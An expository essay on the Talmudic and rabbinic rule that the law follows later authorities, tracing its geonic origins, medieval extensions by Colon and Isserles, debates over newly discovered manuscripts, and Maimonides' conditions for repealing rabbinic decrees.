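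In *Rules of Halakhic Decision in the Talmud*, Abraham divides such rules into two types. A summary rule records the results of a series of disputes that scholars had already decided one by one. A guiding rule is one a judge uses to decide the next dispute. The rule about Rava and Abaye looks like a summary rule, because someone evidently went through their disputes and counted six exceptions. The rule about Rav and Samuel is a guiding rule, because it is based on each man's field of expertise.

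Elchanan Wasserman argued that Yohanan's ranking must be a guiding rule too. If it only summarized past results, Jose could prevail over Judah, and Judah over Meir, without Jose necessarily prevailing over Meir. Yohanan thought it went without saying that Jose prevails over Meir, which makes sense only if he was ranking the men's judgment.

The sages were wary of relying on such rules. Yohanan himself said that no one may draw inferences from general rulings, even those that list their exceptions (Eruvin 27a in *The Soncino Babylonian Talmud*). Rav Mesharshiya said the rules for pairs of sages "are not to be relied upon". According to My Jewish Learning's *Eruvin 47*, the Talmud considers cases that might support him, but explains each one another way. It concludes that he meant only that Rav did not accept the rules. The rules apply only where the Talmud has not stated the law explicitly.

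Some of these rules began as rulings on particular cases. Brandes (2018), in *From Rulings to Rules*, finds that sages generally decided the disputes of the Tannaim one at a time until Yohanan and his school introduced general principles. These led scholars to want more principles, which they produced partly by reading old rulings as general rules.

For example, Rava said that the law follows Resh Lakish against Yohanan "in these three" matters, all from one chapter of tractate Yevamot. Brandes thinks that Rava was only listing his conclusions on that chapter. But elsewhere in the Talmud, his statement is taken to mean that Resh Lakish loses every other dispute with Yohanan. That reading settled whether an animal with a broken thigh is fit to eat if only tender sinews cover the bone. Yohanan had counted such sinews as flesh, and the question was not one of the three, so the law followed him.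 The Tosafists, the French and German commentators of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, struggled to explain why Rava had sided with Resh Lakish on another matter, though this would not contradict his statement if Brandes is right.

### The geonic versions

Hilkheta ke-batrai does not appear in the Talmud. Mordechai Godman's *Hilkheta ke-Batrai*, a Hebrew study of the rule, dates it to the Geonim. The historian Israel Ta-Shma, whom Godman quotes, considered it one of dozens of decision rules that took shape in the time of the Geonim or the Savoraim, as scholars tried to put the Talmud's disputes in order for judges.

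The first works to list such rules are also geonic. One of them, *Seder Tannaim ve-Amoraim* ("The Order of the Tannaim and Amoraim"), circulated in such different forms that Brandes regards it as several lists combined fairly late. The lists probably came from the traditions of the geonic study halls, so it is hard to credit any one scholar with a rule in them.

Yehuda Zvi Stampfer, who studied the early history of hilkheta ke-batrai, distinguishes various approaches to it among the Geonim. Later writers also attribute quite different rules to the Geonim. In the version that *Taking Precedent Seriously* quotes, later Amoraim settle an older dispute. Even if the law normally follows scholar A against scholar B, it follows B when later Amoraim share his opinion. Yom Tov of Seville reported a similar tradition from "all the Geonim", under which a lone opinion prevails over the majority if later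 Amoraim adopted it.

Asher ben Jehiel quoted the Geonim as saying that from Abaye and Rava onward, the law follows the later authorities. In this version, the rule applies only from the fourth century on, and a later sage's own view prevails over his predecessor's even when he is not choosing between older opinions.

### Why the rule starts with Abaye and Rava

An older rule holds that the law does not follow a student against his teacher. Later sages were often students of earlier ones, so this rule would frequently conflict with the rule that the law follows later authorities. The common solution is to apply the older rule to the period before Abaye and Rava and the later-authority rule from their time on.

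The Tosafists wrote that the rule begins with Abaye and Rava because sages from then on took more care than their predecessors to establish the law correctly. According to Joseph Colon, a fifteenth-century rabbi in Italy, a student in the early generations learned only the collection of traditions that his own teacher used. Some learned the version of Hiyya and Oshaia, others that of Bar Kappara or Levi. A student who disagreed with his teacher therefore had no source that the teacher lacked. By the time of Abaye and Rava, students learned all the versions and tried to reconcile them, so they could find sources their teachers had overlooked.

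Colon's main evidence is a story in tractate Ta'anit about a fast that Rava declared. When Rava prayed for rain and none came, he said that a lack of learning could not be the reason. In the days of Rav Judah, two generations earlier, scholars had concentrated on the laws of damages, whereas Rava's contemporaries knew even the obscure tractate Uktzin in thirteen versions. Yet Rav Judah's prayers had brought rain. The story supports Colon's claim that learning had expanded, though it also suggests that the earlier generation may have been more pious.

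The Tosafists' explanation limits the rule's scope. As Godman points out, a single improvement in method gives everyone after it an advantage over everyone before it, but gives a sage of the seventh generation no advantage over one of the fifth, since both studied in the new way. The Tosafists report that Jacob Tam, the most prominent of them, refused to follow Rav Papa against Rava. Papa was later, but Rava had been his teacher, was the greater scholar and already counted as one of the "later ones".

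Other medieval authorities thought that the law should follow Papa. In a dispute about the Sabbath, Zerahyah Halevi ruled like Papa because Papa was later, and Nahmanides objected that Rava was Papa's teacher. Solomon ibn Adret defended Zerahyah by noting that the law follows Rava against Rav Nachman, even though Rava was Nachman's student. He held that the law follows the teacher only if the student argued the point in front of him. Other medieval authorities asked instead whether the student disagreed during his teacher's lifetime or after the teacher's death.

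Ta-Shma concluded that the date mattered only in disputes between teacher and student, and that in all other disputes the later Amora prevailed even before Abaye and Rava. This would explain why Alfasi sometimes applied the rule to earlier Amoraim. But two passages are difficult to fit into this theory. The Tosafists refused to follow Rav Huna against Yohanan on the ground that the rule covers only the later Amoraim, although Huna was Rav's student, not Yohanan's. Asher likewise rejected Alfasi's decision for Nachman over Yohanan. He argued that the rule did not yet apply, and that since Yohanan prevails even over Samuel, Nachman's teacher, he certainly prevails over Nachman.

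### A blessing over oil and myrtle

In a simpler case, a diner receives scented oil and a sprig of myrtle and has to know which to bless over. Of the two early schools of Tannaim, the House of Shammai chose the oil and the House of Hillel chose the myrtle. Rabban Gamaliel sided with the House of Shammai, because people enjoy oil both for its smell and for rubbing on the skin, but myrtle only for its smell.

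Yohanan said that the law follows the sage who casts the deciding opinion, so the diner blesses over the oil. Rava said that the law follows the House of Hillel, so the diner blesses over the myrtle. Alfasi ruled like Rava for three reasons. Rava was the later authority, since he lived in the century after Yohanan, he belonged to the period that starts with him and Abaye, and he was not Yohanan's student.

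Here hilkheta ke-batrai settled which of two other decision rules to use. Asher preferred to deny that there was a conflict, because he thought Gamaliel had only explained the view of Shammai's school and so nobody had given a deciding opinion.

Medieval authorities did not always follow the rule, even when choosing between rabbis of the Talmud. The Tosafists declined to follow Rav Ashi, one of the last Amoraim, on a question that depended on an older dispute between Yohanan and Resh Lakish. Godman also lists six places where Rabad preferred the later Amora and Maimonides disregarded who was later. In a letter about the Sabbath laws, Maimonides mentions that Ravina, whose view supported his own, was a later authority, but only after giving two other arguments.

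### Alfasi on the two Talmuds

The most influential early use of the rule is at the end of Alfasi's treatment of tractate Eruvin, where he compares whole Talmuds instead of individual sages. The Babylonian passage he discusses begins when Ulla, an Amora visiting a colleague, hears a man knock on the door on the Sabbath. Ulla curses him for desecrating the day, since he thinks the sages forbade making any sound. Rabbah replies that they forbade only musical sounds.

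The Talmud raises four objections to Rabbah and answers all of them. One is based on a source that permits making water drip noisily on the Sabbath for a sick person, which implies that doing so for a healthy person is forbidden. Abaye assumed that the noise was meant to wake the patient, which would mean that even unmusical sounds are forbidden. The Talmud answers that the patient was awake and the sound was meant to lull him to sleep, so it was close to music.

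Hananel, one of Alfasi's teachers, found such answers too forced to rely on and ruled like Ulla, as Zur explains in *The Amoraic controversy, halakha and authority in Bavli Eruvin 104a* (2021). Others supported Ulla by citing the Jerusalem Talmud, in which Rabbi Eleazar forbids making any sound on the Sabbath. Alfasi rejected this argument because "we rely upon our Talmud because it is later", as translated in My Jewish Learning's *Rabbi Isaac Alfasi*. He adds that its sages knew the Jerusalem Talmud better than his own generation did and would not have permitted the noise unless they were certain that Eleazar's statement should not be followed.

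Alfasi built on a responsum of Hai Gaon, who headed the academy at Pumbedita in the early eleventh century. Hai wrote that people may rely on the Jerusalem Talmud where it does not contradict the Babylonian, but must not follow it where it does. Isaiah di Trani agreed that the Babylonian Talmud prevails, but his reason was that its compilers wrote it as a guide to practice, not that it was later.

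Alfasi's argument gives a reason to reject Eleazar's view, but it does not by itself decide between Ulla and Rabbah, who argue face to face in the same Talmud. To decide between them, Alfasi also had to assume that the Babylonian discussion supports Rabbah's view because it answers every objection to it. Hananel could have accepted everything Alfasi said about the two Talmuds and still have forbidden the knock.

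### The argument from knowledge

Asher used the same reasoning for individual sages. He wrote that we follow the later Amoraim because they knew the earlier ones' reasoning as well as their own and decided between them. The argument is that a later authority who knew the earlier one's reasoning and still disagreed must have seen a reason to reject it. The earlier authority never heard that reason and would presumably have given way if he had, so a judge who knows less than either of them should follow the later one.

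The rule requires only that the later sage have more material available than his predecessors had and be able to understand it. He does not have to be greater than they were. Colon conceded that Rav, Samuel and Yohanan surpassed Abaye and Rava, and Asher thought the Tannaim greater than the Amoraim.

The argument also makes sense of ibn Adret's exception. A teacher who hears his student's objection and is not persuaded has considered both sides, so the student knows no more than he does. If the student thinks of the objection only after the teacher has died, the teacher never had the chance to consider it.

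The first weakness is that the later authority may not have known the earlier view. The Babylonian passage about noise never mentions Eleazar. Alfasi inferred from its sages' general learning that they had considered Eleazar's statement and rejected it, but they may not have had it in mind.

The assumption that the earlier authority would have conceded is also uncertain. In his instruction about his own written rulings, Rava allowed that he might have had an answer he did not live to give. Godman quotes a popular saying to the same effect, that the gates of answers are never locked.

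If the argument succeeds, it does not depend on Abaye and Rava, or even on the Talmud. Any scholar who has read his predecessors could invoke it. Medieval authorities eventually applied the rule to disputes that arose after the Talmud.

### Elon's reading

Menachem Elon regarded hilkheta ke-batrai as the great principle of decision in Jewish law. He thought the law needed it to give later scholars the authority to rule according to the circumstances and problems of their own time. A later scholar approached his decision with humility, out of reverence for the earlier authorities, but once he reached a conclusion, the law followed his ruling.

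Ta-Shma thought the rule had the opposite effect. It told a judge how to choose between sages of the Talmud, and so left him with less discretion. The judge himself was not one of the "later ones". Ta-Shma agreed that judges had considerable independence, but traced it to other principles, such as the saying that Jephthah in his generation is like Samuel in his.

The early cases support Ta-Shma's reading. Alfasi permitted the knock on the door because the Babylonian sages knew more than he did, and he claimed no authority of his own as a still later scholar. Changed circumstances played no part in that ruling or in his decision about the oil and the myrtle. The argument from knowledge depends on later scholars having heard the reasons of earlier ones. Elon's reading needs a different premise, that the latest judge best understands the conditions in which people will live by his ruling. That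 may be a good reason to follow him, but Alfasi, Asher and Colon did not give it. Elon's description fits better from the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when Ashkenazic scholars began to count the court deciding the case among the later authorities, as Ta-Shma acknowledged.

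## How the rule was extended to medieval authorities, and its limits

Joseph Colon, the fifteenth-century rabbi who explained why the rule starts with Abaye and Rava, also used it to dispute a colleague's ruling. The colleague had told a woman she was free to marry, although an earlier betrothal may have bound her to another man. Colon listed eight medieval authorities who would have required a bill of divorce first. Some of them, including Asher ben Jehiel and his son Jacob, were the latest decisors. Colon wrote that a judge should follow the latest decisors even when they are lenient, and so certainly when they are strict.

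None of the eight was a sage of the Talmud. The Geonim had made the rule for disputes among Amoraim, so Colon needed an argument for extending it. He took one from Alfasi, who had preferred the Babylonian Talmud because its sages knew the Jerusalem Talmud. Later decisors likewise know what the earlier ones said. Colon did not have to rely heavily on the rule in this case, since many authorities agreed with him and a mistake could have led to adultery.

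### From the Amoraim to the decisors

Israel Ta-Shma, whose history of the rule Godman quotes at length, thought that Ashkenazic scholars first applied the rule to post-Talmudic decisors in the fourteenth century. He connected the change with twelfth-century Christian Europe, where people had begun to think that the moderns might see farther than the ancients, as in the parable of the dwarf on the giant's shoulders. This attitude did not take hold in the Islamic world, and Ta-Shma thought this was why Sephardic scholars extended the rule so much later. He counted Maimonides and Caro among the Sephardic authorities who did not apply it to decisors at all.

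The date fits what Asher wrote in Spain in the early fourteenth century. A correspondent doubted that anyone could set aside an interpretation by Jacob ibn Shoshan, a revered scholar who had died. Asher answered that even Rashi's own descendants had contradicted Rashi. He then cited the Geonim's rule and concluded that "ours is preferable". One of Asher's grandsons later quoted him against an opponent who thought the rule covered only Amoraim.

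The cultural explanation is less certain. Isaiah di Trani used the parable without basing his independence on hilkheta ke-batrai, and Colon could extend the rule with Alfasi's reasoning alone. Godman also doubts that Ashkenazim and Sephardim divided so clearly. David ibn Zimra, who was born in Spain, cited the rule when he argued that later scholars may correct an old practice, but his student Bezalel Ashkenazi limited the rule to the time before the Talmud was complete.

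Moses Alashkar, a Spanish-born rabbi who wrote soon after Colon, could hardly believe that Colon had made such a claim. He argued that the Geonim were comparing sages they had studied, and that only prophets could have known that scholars not yet born would deserve the same preference. He also argued that any cutoff for the rule would be arbitrary, and that a rule without one would be laughable, because his own generation compared worse with the early ones than an ape does with a man.

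Godman answers the point about prophecy with Asher's reasoning, which requires only that later scholars have read their predecessors, not that they surpass them. The question about a cutoff is harder to answer, but Alashkar accepted that when later authorities decide between two earlier opinions, people follow their decision. His real objection was to a later scholar who contradicts the earlier ones on his own authority.

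### The conditions in Isserles' gloss

In another responsum, Colon answered a correspondent who worried about an obvious escape from the rule. If a judge can always say that the later decisor had not known the earlier view, the rule has no force. Colon replied that this excuse works for a stray responsum but not for a famous book. Moses Isserles adopted the answer in his gloss to the civil-law part of Caro's *Shulchan Arukh* (1563), at Hoshen Mishpat 25:2. The reasoning has four steps:

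1. An earlier authority's view appears in a book that scholars know well.
2. Later decisors rule the other way. Since the book was in circulation, the judge presumes that they had read it.
3. Because they knew the view and still disagreed, he presumes that they had a good reason.
4. He follows the later decisors.

Colon added that "we in our poverty" may not go back and rule in favor of the earlier authority, because the later authorities understood him better than we do.

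The judge may presume, without proof, that the later decisors had the earlier view in mind. David ibn Zimra required more than this presumption. In a case in Egypt where Maimonides and Asher disagreed, he followed Maimonides, the earlier of the two, because the communities of the region had accepted Maimonides' rulings and because Asher had not quoted Maimonides' view and refuted it.

Isserles makes an exception when a Gaon's responsum comes to light that no book had mentioned. If later decisors disagree with it, the judge need not follow them, because they may never have seen it and might have changed their minds if they had. Isserles does not, however, require the judge to follow the Gaon.

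Samuel de Medina, a sixteenth-century authority in Salonica, stated the exception more strongly, saying that in such cases the law follows the earlier view. He once ruled on whether a remarried woman could stay with her second husband. A previous decisor had argued for leniency before Nachmanides' responsa were printed. De Medina set that argument aside, partly for this reason, and did not allow her to stay.

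Moses Alsheikh, who lived in Safed in the same century, applied Colon's condition to one of Colon's own rulings. Colon had been lenient about a kind of interest that the Tosafists and two other medieval authorities forbade. He had not mentioned the Tosafists' view, so Alsheikh assumed that he had overlooked it and did not accept his being later as sufficient reason to follow him. Alsheikh also thought that the rule did not apply when the earlier authority's rank was too far above the later one's. In his view, a scholar of his own era could not override the Tosafists by being later, just as an Amora could not override a Tanna.

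Abraham ha-Levi, a rabbi in Cairo born around 1650, defined the limit partly in years. He wrote that the decisors who forbid disagreement mean disagreement with remote pillars of the law, such as Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher. In his view, a scholar may certainly dispute someone only a century or two older, such as Alsheikh, and the law then follows the later scholar. Alashkar had called this sort of cutoff arbitrary, though ha-Levi based his on the standing of particular authors as well as their age.

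### Manuscripts that the codifiers never saw

Isserles was thinking of an occasional forgotten responsum. Since then, scholars have found and published many medieval works that had lain in libraries for centuries, and some contradict the Shulchan Arukh. If Caro and Isserles never saw these works, Isserles' exception seems to let a judge reconsider their rulings.

Ovadia Yosef, the Sephardi chief rabbi, accepted this, citing Isserles' gloss, and applied it to opening a bottle on the Sabbath when doing so separates a ring from the cap. The Mishnah lets a person break a jar to reach the dried figs inside, provided he does not mean to make a vessel. The Talmud limits this to a jar already broken and glued back together. The Tosafists and Asher treated the limit as law, and Caro followed them. But Eliezer ben Joel and the *Or Zarua*, two medieval German authorities, held that the limit follows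 only one Tanna's opinion and that the law permits breaking a sound jar. Alfasi and Maimonides had left the limit out, which suggests that they agreed. Yosef concluded that Caro would probably have been lenient had he seen these opinions, and he permitted opening the bottle.

Shalom Messas, a Sephardic chief rabbi of Jerusalem, objected to such arguments because Sephardim follow Caro even against a thousand other decisors. Yosef replied with a list of authorities who had reasoned as he did, but he would not assume that Caro would have changed his mind when doing so might lead people to recite an unnecessary blessing. *Avnei Nezer*, a collection of responsa from nineteenth-century Poland, similarly holds that a judge follows Isserles' rulings even where Isserles missed an earlier view, because communities have accepted those rulings.

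The best-known opponent of relying on manuscripts is the Hazon Ish. Moshe Bleich (1993), in *The Role of Manuscripts in Halakhic Decision-Making*, collects his arguments from scattered letters and commentaries. The Hazon Ish thought that a scholar of Caro's stature may have knowingly followed a minority, so one more opinion on the other side would not necessarily have changed his ruling. A newly found manuscript also cannot show what the majority held, because many authorities never published their views and many books have been lost.

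He also worried that the texts themselves might be inaccurate. Generations of scholars had studied and corrected the standard works, but nobody had corrected a manuscript that sat unread, and a careless copyist could have changed its whole meaning. He raised this doubt about the commentary of Hananel, Alfasi's teacher, which the publishers of the Vilna Talmud had printed from a manuscript. The Mishnah Berurah had readily used the same commentary, for example to confirm Caro's guess about what Alfasi meant in a passage on damaged citrons for the festival of Sukkot.

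According to *Archeology Part 2* (2018), the scholar Zvi Yehuda, who grew up close to the Hazon Ish, quoted him as saying that even Moses' Torah scroll would be invalid if it did not fit the received tradition. Shnayer Leiman disagreed with Yehuda, and some of the Hazon Ish's rulings suggest that his view was milder. The Hazon Ish once preferred Solomon Luria's opinion because the later authorities who disagreed did not have Luria's book. On another question, he set aside the view of an eighteenth-century scholar who wrote without access to Nachmanides. Both rulings apply Isserles' exception to authorities after Caro. Bleich thinks this is consistent, since those authorities never gained the special standing of the Shulchan Arukh.

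Whether a manuscript should matter depends on how likely the later authority would have been to change his mind had he seen it. Jacob Ettlinger, a nineteenth-century German rabbi, seemed to have an unusually good case for departing from Caro. Caro had allowed a husband to lie on his bride's bed in the days after their first intercourse, when the couple must keep apart, although he forbade this during menstruation. The distinction came from Abraham ben David's explanation of a remark by Hai Gaon. A collection of geonic responsa printed in 1858 explained the remark differently. Ettlinger concluded that Caro had relied on a misunderstanding, and he prohibited the practice.

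Few rabbis followed Ettlinger. Ovadia Yosef, who was usually willing to use such discoveries, pointed out that Abraham ben David had also defended the distinction as reasonable in itself. The distinction was therefore his own opinion and could stand even if he had misread Hai. Caro might have kept his ruling after seeing the new text.

In a dispute over Sabbath enclosures, it is less clear what Isserles would have done. An eruv is a symbolic boundary that lets people carry things outdoors on the Sabbath, but it does not work in a public domain as defined by Torah-level law. Caro recorded two definitions of a public domain. One requires streets sixteen cubits wide, and the other also requires 600,000 people to pass through every day. Isserles wrote that no public domain existed in his time, so he apparently accepted the second requirement. In the nineteenth century, the responsa collection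 *Mishkenot Ya'akov* listed newly found medieval sources that did not require the 600,000, and argued that Isserles would have ruled differently had he known of them. *Bet Efrayim* replied that nobody can know what most medieval authorities thought, and that Jews had accepted Isserles' rulings anyway. Yechiel Mikhel Epstein, who wrote the code *Arukh HaShulchan*, accepted the argument of *Mishkenot Ya'akov* but found another reason to permit the enclosures.

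Bleich observes that Ettlinger relied on his manuscript to rule more strictly, and doubts that rabbis like Ettlinger would have relied on one to permit something. He reports that contemporary authorities generally give new manuscripts little weight against settled law. One of the weaker reasons for rejecting them comes from Moshe Feinstein, who attributed a newly printed passage to an incompetent student because he was convinced that its view was wrong. That reasoning would let a decisor reject any manuscript that contradicts a view he is sure of.

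### Who the "later ones" are

Isserles tells judges to follow the later decisors but does not say who they are. Suppose a Gaon forbade a practice in a famous book, Asher read the book and permitted the practice, and a judge in sixteenth-century Poland finds the Gaon more convincing. The judge has to permit the practice if the "later ones" are Asher and other authorities of the fairly recent past, but he can forbid it if they include every living judge, since he is later than Asher.

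In *Taking Precedent Seriously*, Washofsky has little doubt that Isserles meant a known group of past authorities whose rulings Ashkenazic communities already followed. Ta-Shma thought that Isserles also meant the scholars of his own generation. In the notes to *Re-examining progressive halakhah*, Washofsky replies that the gloss merely quotes Colon. The historian Israel Yuval showed from Colon's responsa that his "later ones" were Ashkenazic scholars of the early fourteenth century, before the calamities of 1348–49. In the preface to his *Darkhei Moshe*, Isserles also complained that Caro ignored other great scholars in favor of a few authorities, even though those few were earlier. Washofsky thinks Isserles would hardly have counted his own contemporaries among the great scholars.

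The main evidence against Washofsky concerns Isserles' teacher, Shalom Shakhna, who refused to write a law code. Shakhna feared that other judges would follow his book because the law follows the later authority, when a judge has only what his own eyes see to go by. If Shakhna thought a living scholar could be the latest authority, his student Isserles may have thought so too. Washofsky thinks it more likely that Shakhna was worried about future generations.

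Shakhna's refusal to publish his code is evidence against a closed list of fourteenth-century authors, because a sixteenth-century book could apparently join it. But it does not show that the rule freed judges to decide for themselves. Shakhna expected them to treat his book as binding, and he appealed to a different maxim, Rava's, to protect their independence. If every judge were automatically the latest authority, Shakhna could have published his code without worrying that it would bind them.

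Isserles' gloss to the preceding paragraph of the code, which Sefaria translates, also supports Washofsky. Isserles repeats Asher's permission to dispute the codifiers with conclusive proofs, but adds that the judge should not be lenient where widely accepted works are strict, unless his teachers passed down the lenient practice. These conditions would make little sense if being later were enough. A judge may follow the Gaon over Asher only if he has proofs.

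A decisor can therefore be independent without relying on hilkheta ke-batrai. In *Setting the Table*, Broyde and Pill (2020) describe Epstein as a "fiercely independent" scholar who preferred his own reading of the Talmud to the opinions of past rabbis. But he rarely rejected a practice with broad rabbinic support, even when he thought it was wrong.

### Caro's majority of three

Caro bound judges to past authorities too, but chose different ones. He normally followed any two of Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher who agreed, except in some places where most other scholars opposed their view and practice had followed the opposing view. When Asher, the latest of the three, disagreed with the other two, Caro usually sided with them, while Isserles' rule favored Asher. Isserles complained that Caro's choices contradicted the customs of his own region, most of which followed later authorities.

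Feinstein thought these three were chosen because they wrote to state settled law, whereas many other great medieval scholars wrote mainly to work through the arguments. Isserles disagreed with the choice because he thought the Tosafists and others had also meant to give rulings. According to an old report, almost two hundred rabbis endorsed Caro's method when his *Beit Yosef* appeared. Bleich points out that this would support the method but would not explain why Ashkenazim follow Isserles.

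Abraham calls Caro's approach "mechanical" because Caro counts opinions without asking which is right. Much the same criticism applies to Isserles' rule when a judge goes by date alone. Isserles' rule has a better justification, though, because a later authority who has read both sides may have learned from comparing them. A majority of three authors who lived at different times lacks this justification, since the earliest could not have considered the others' objections.

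### When two later authorities disagree

The rule does not settle a dispute between two later authorities who worked at the same time without knowing each other's views. A judge then has to decide by proof or fall back on other rules, such as leaving disputed money with whoever holds it. If one authority had read the other, the same reasoning applies, and the later of the two should prevail.

Yair Bacharach, a seventeenth-century German rabbi, applied the rule to two leading commentators on the civil-law part of the Shulchan Arukh, Joshua Falk and Shabbetai ha-Kohen. Where Isserles had recorded a dispute without choosing a side, Bacharach treated the commentators' decision as explicit law. If they had not decided, a court should not make the defendant pay. If they disagreed with each other, the court should follow Shabbetai, who was later and had responded to Falk, even if this meant taking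 money from the defendant. Bacharach had heard that judges were very reluctant to take money from a defendant against Falk's opinion. He considered saying that a judge who followed Falk had at least not erred in explicit law, but he kept to his view except where the judges had good reason to think that Shabbetai was wrong.

His exception restores much of the discretion that the rule was supposed to remove, because judges have to examine Shabbetai's argument before they know whether to follow him. Shabbetai would probably have approved, since he wrote in his treatise on seizing disputed property that when great authorities disagree, everything depends on the judge hearing the case. A dispute that earlier judges could not settle becomes a legal doubt only if this judge cannot settle it either.

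## Repealing a rabbinic decree

A judge with conclusive proofs may dispute a codifier's reading of the Talmud, but such proofs are of little use against a decree, which is legislation rather than interpretation. Under Mishnah Eduyot 1:5, a court can set aside another court's words only if it is greater than the other court in both wisdom and number.

The Mishnah states this rule while explaining that the sages recorded minority opinions so that a later court could rely on them.

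### Readings of the Mishnah

How the two statements fit together depends partly on the word that joins them, which is "for" in Sefaria's translation and "but" in Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot*. The commentary on Sefaria's page treats the statements as two ways to overturn an earlier decision. A later court of any standing may adopt a recorded dissent, but if none was recorded, the later court must be greater than the earlier one.

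Obadiah of Bertinoro, a fifteenth-century Italian commentator, thought the rule protects a court's decision to follow a minority opinion. Suppose most sages forbade something, one permitted it, and a court followed the one. According to Bertinoro's explanation, translated in *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 5*, a later court cannot return to the majority's view unless it is greater than the first. Both readings let a court adopt a minority opinion, but in Bertinoro's, the decision also binds later courts that are not greater.

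In the next paragraph of the Mishnah (also in Torah in Motion), Rabbi Judah, a second-century Tanna, gave a less generous reason for keeping the losing opinions. If someone claims to have received one of them as a tradition, people can tell him that what he heard was only a particular sage's rejected view.

The Mishnah's wording covers any court's "words", and the surrounding discussion concerns ordinary disputes about the law. Maimonides let later courts reverse their predecessors' interpretations of Scripture, so he had to confine the rule to decrees, enactments and customs that a court had instituted.

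### Maimonides' conditions for repeal

A court that wants to be rid of an old decree has to work through several questions under Maimonides' code (Laws of Rebels 2:2–7, in Sefaria's translation):

1. Did the decree spread? If most of the community never took it up, it is void, and no court may force people to keep it. If earlier courts thought it had spread, and a later court investigates and finds that it had not, the later court may repeal it even if it is the lesser court.
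2. If the decree did spread, was it a safeguard, meaning a prohibition that keeps people from coming close to breaking Torah-level law? If so, no later court can repeal it, however great.
3. If it was not a safeguard, is the later court greater in wisdom and number? Only a greater court may repeal it, even if the reason for the decree has disappeared.
4. If repeal is impossible, would a temporary suspension be enough? Any court may suspend any decree for a time, including a safeguard.

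Joseph Caro was unsure whether the rule about decrees that had not spread also covers a decree that Jews everywhere once kept but later abandoned. If it does, people can eventually free themselves from a decree by ignoring it, once a court recognizes that they have stopped keeping it. Michael Abraham thinks a decree abandoned in this way remains in force.

Maimonides' example of a safeguard is the ban on eating poultry with milk. The Torah forbids cooking a kid in its mother's milk, and by tradition this covers other meat but not poultry. If people ate chicken in milk because the verse does not mention it, someone would permit venison for the same reason, and then beef. Eventually someone would permit goat in goat's milk, as long as the milk did not come from the kid's mother.

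Maimonides adds that the court must tell people that such a ban is a decree. If it presented poultry as part of the Torah's prohibition, it would break the command not to add to the Torah. Rabad, an early critic of Maimonides, rejected this. He thought no safeguard could break that command, which he applied to cases like wearing five ritual fringes instead of four.

Later courts may not know which prohibitions began as safeguards. The *Sefer ha-Chinukh*, quoted in Sefaria's *Rabbinic Goldilocks*, tells every court to investigate thoroughly before it permits something that people treat as forbidden, even if the letter of the law allows it, because an earlier court may have known it was allowed and banned it as a safeguard.

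Moses Sofer, the leading Hungarian rabbi of the early nineteenth century, narrowed the absolute protection of safeguards, holding in a responsum (Yoreh De'ah 13) that it lasts only while the reason for the safeguard exists. Once the reason has gone, a greater court may repeal the safeguard like any other decree. His view leaves far fewer decrees permanently beyond repeal, but it frees nobody from a safeguard today because it still requires a greater court.

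### Greater "in number"

Every Sanhedrin had 71 judges, so it is hard to see how one could exceed another in number. Maimonides raised this question and answered that one counts the sages of the generation who agreed with the court's decision. Bertinoro counted the students in each court's academy, and measured wisdom by comparing the heads of the two academies. Rabad took "number" to mean years, so the later court had to be older.

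According to Maimonides, a later court needs broader agreement among scholars to repeal a decree than the original court had for issuing it, so a decree is harder to repeal the more scholars supported it at the start.

Nobody can meet this condition without a Sanhedrin. Abraham (2011), in *Repealing and Revising Enactments in Our Time*, complains that many laws need renewal, but nobody changes them because there is no court and people believe in the decline of the generations. In *Authority and Change in Halakha, Lecture 15*, he mentions a more hopeful view from Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Palestine under British rule. Kook held that the requirement of a greater court is itself a law, which a restored Sanhedrin could annul.

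### Temporary suspension

Maimonides let even a lesser court suspend a decree, because any court may suspend Torah-level law in an emergency and a decree should not be treated more strictly than Torah law. He compared the court to a doctor who amputates a hand or foot to save the patient's life. The classic case is the prophet Elijah, who offered a sacrifice on Mount Carmel to discredit the prophets of Baal, although the Torah forbids sacrifices outside the Temple. A court that suspends a law in this way may not declare the exception to be the law.

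The code sets no limit on how long a suspension may last. In *Rebels, Chapter 2*, an online exchange, one of Abraham's readers quotes Zvi Hirsch Chajes, who found in Caro's commentary the rule that a suspension lasts as long as its original reason does. The reader thought that Maimonides meant only brief, specific measures, and that anything more would amount to a change in the law. Abraham replied that a temporary measure can remain in force indefinitely if nobody ends it. If Abraham and Chajes are right, a court with no power to repeal a decree could still suspend it for centuries. Unlike a repealed decree, it would come back into force when the emergency ended.

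### Gentile oil

Rabad thought that Maimonides had made some decrees too easy to repeal. In his view, no court, not even Elijah's, can repeal a decree that has gained general acceptance. He relied on the Talmud's discussion of oil made by gentiles (Avodah Zarah 35b–37a).

According to the Mishnah, "Rebbi and his court permitted oil" (Sefaria's translation, *Jerusalem Talmud Avodah Zarah 2.8*). "Rebbi" normally means Judah ha-Nasi, and My Jewish Learning's *Avodah Zarah 36* reads it that way. But Fuchsberg Center's *Avodah Zarah, Daf Lamed Vav, Part 2* identifies this Rebbi as Judah ha-Nasi's grandson, Judah Nesiah.

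Rav and Samuel disagreed about where the ban had come from. Rav said that Daniel, the biblical figure at the Babylonian court, had issued it. Samuel thought it was a later rule, made because gentile oil might have touched liquid from impure vessels. Samuel cited the rule about greater courts against Rav's view, which implied that Judah had overruled Daniel.

The Talmud also attributes the ban to the disciples of Shammai and Hillel, which made the repeal harder to justify because Yohanan had taught that a court can annul another court's decisions except for eighteen decrees of those two schools. In the Soncino translation, *Avodoh Zoroh*, he says that "even were Elijah and his Court to come", people must not listen to Elijah.

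Rav Mesharsheya solved the problem by explaining that the eighteen decrees were special because they had spread among most Jews, while the ban on oil had not. Yohanan himself had reported that the sages investigated the matter before they permitted oil. According to Sefaria's *Shemen Akum*, they also relied on two Tannaim who had taught that a court should not impose a decree unless most of the public can live with it.

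Judah's court therefore only had to find out whether people were following the ban. It did not have to show that it was greater than its predecessors or that the reason for the ban had lapsed. This case is the basis for Maimonides' rule about decrees that fail to spread.

After Judah Nesiah had repealed two prohibitions, some colleagues pressed him to repeal a third. He refused, so that his court would not get a reputation for permitting things. Maimonides took this as a warning, and his code says that a court that has permitted two things should not hurry to permit another.

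Mesharsheya's explanation partly supports Rabad. He said that the eighteen decrees could not be repealed because they had spread, and he did not mention safeguards. Maimonides had to add the condition about safeguards himself to explain why a greater court may repeal other widespread decrees. But on Rabad's reading, no court can repeal a decree that has spread, and a lesser court can repeal one that has not, so it is unclear when the Mishnah's greater court would be needed. Caro and David ibn Zimra defended Maimonides by treating the eighteen decrees as an exception.

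### Fruit for the markets of Jerusalem

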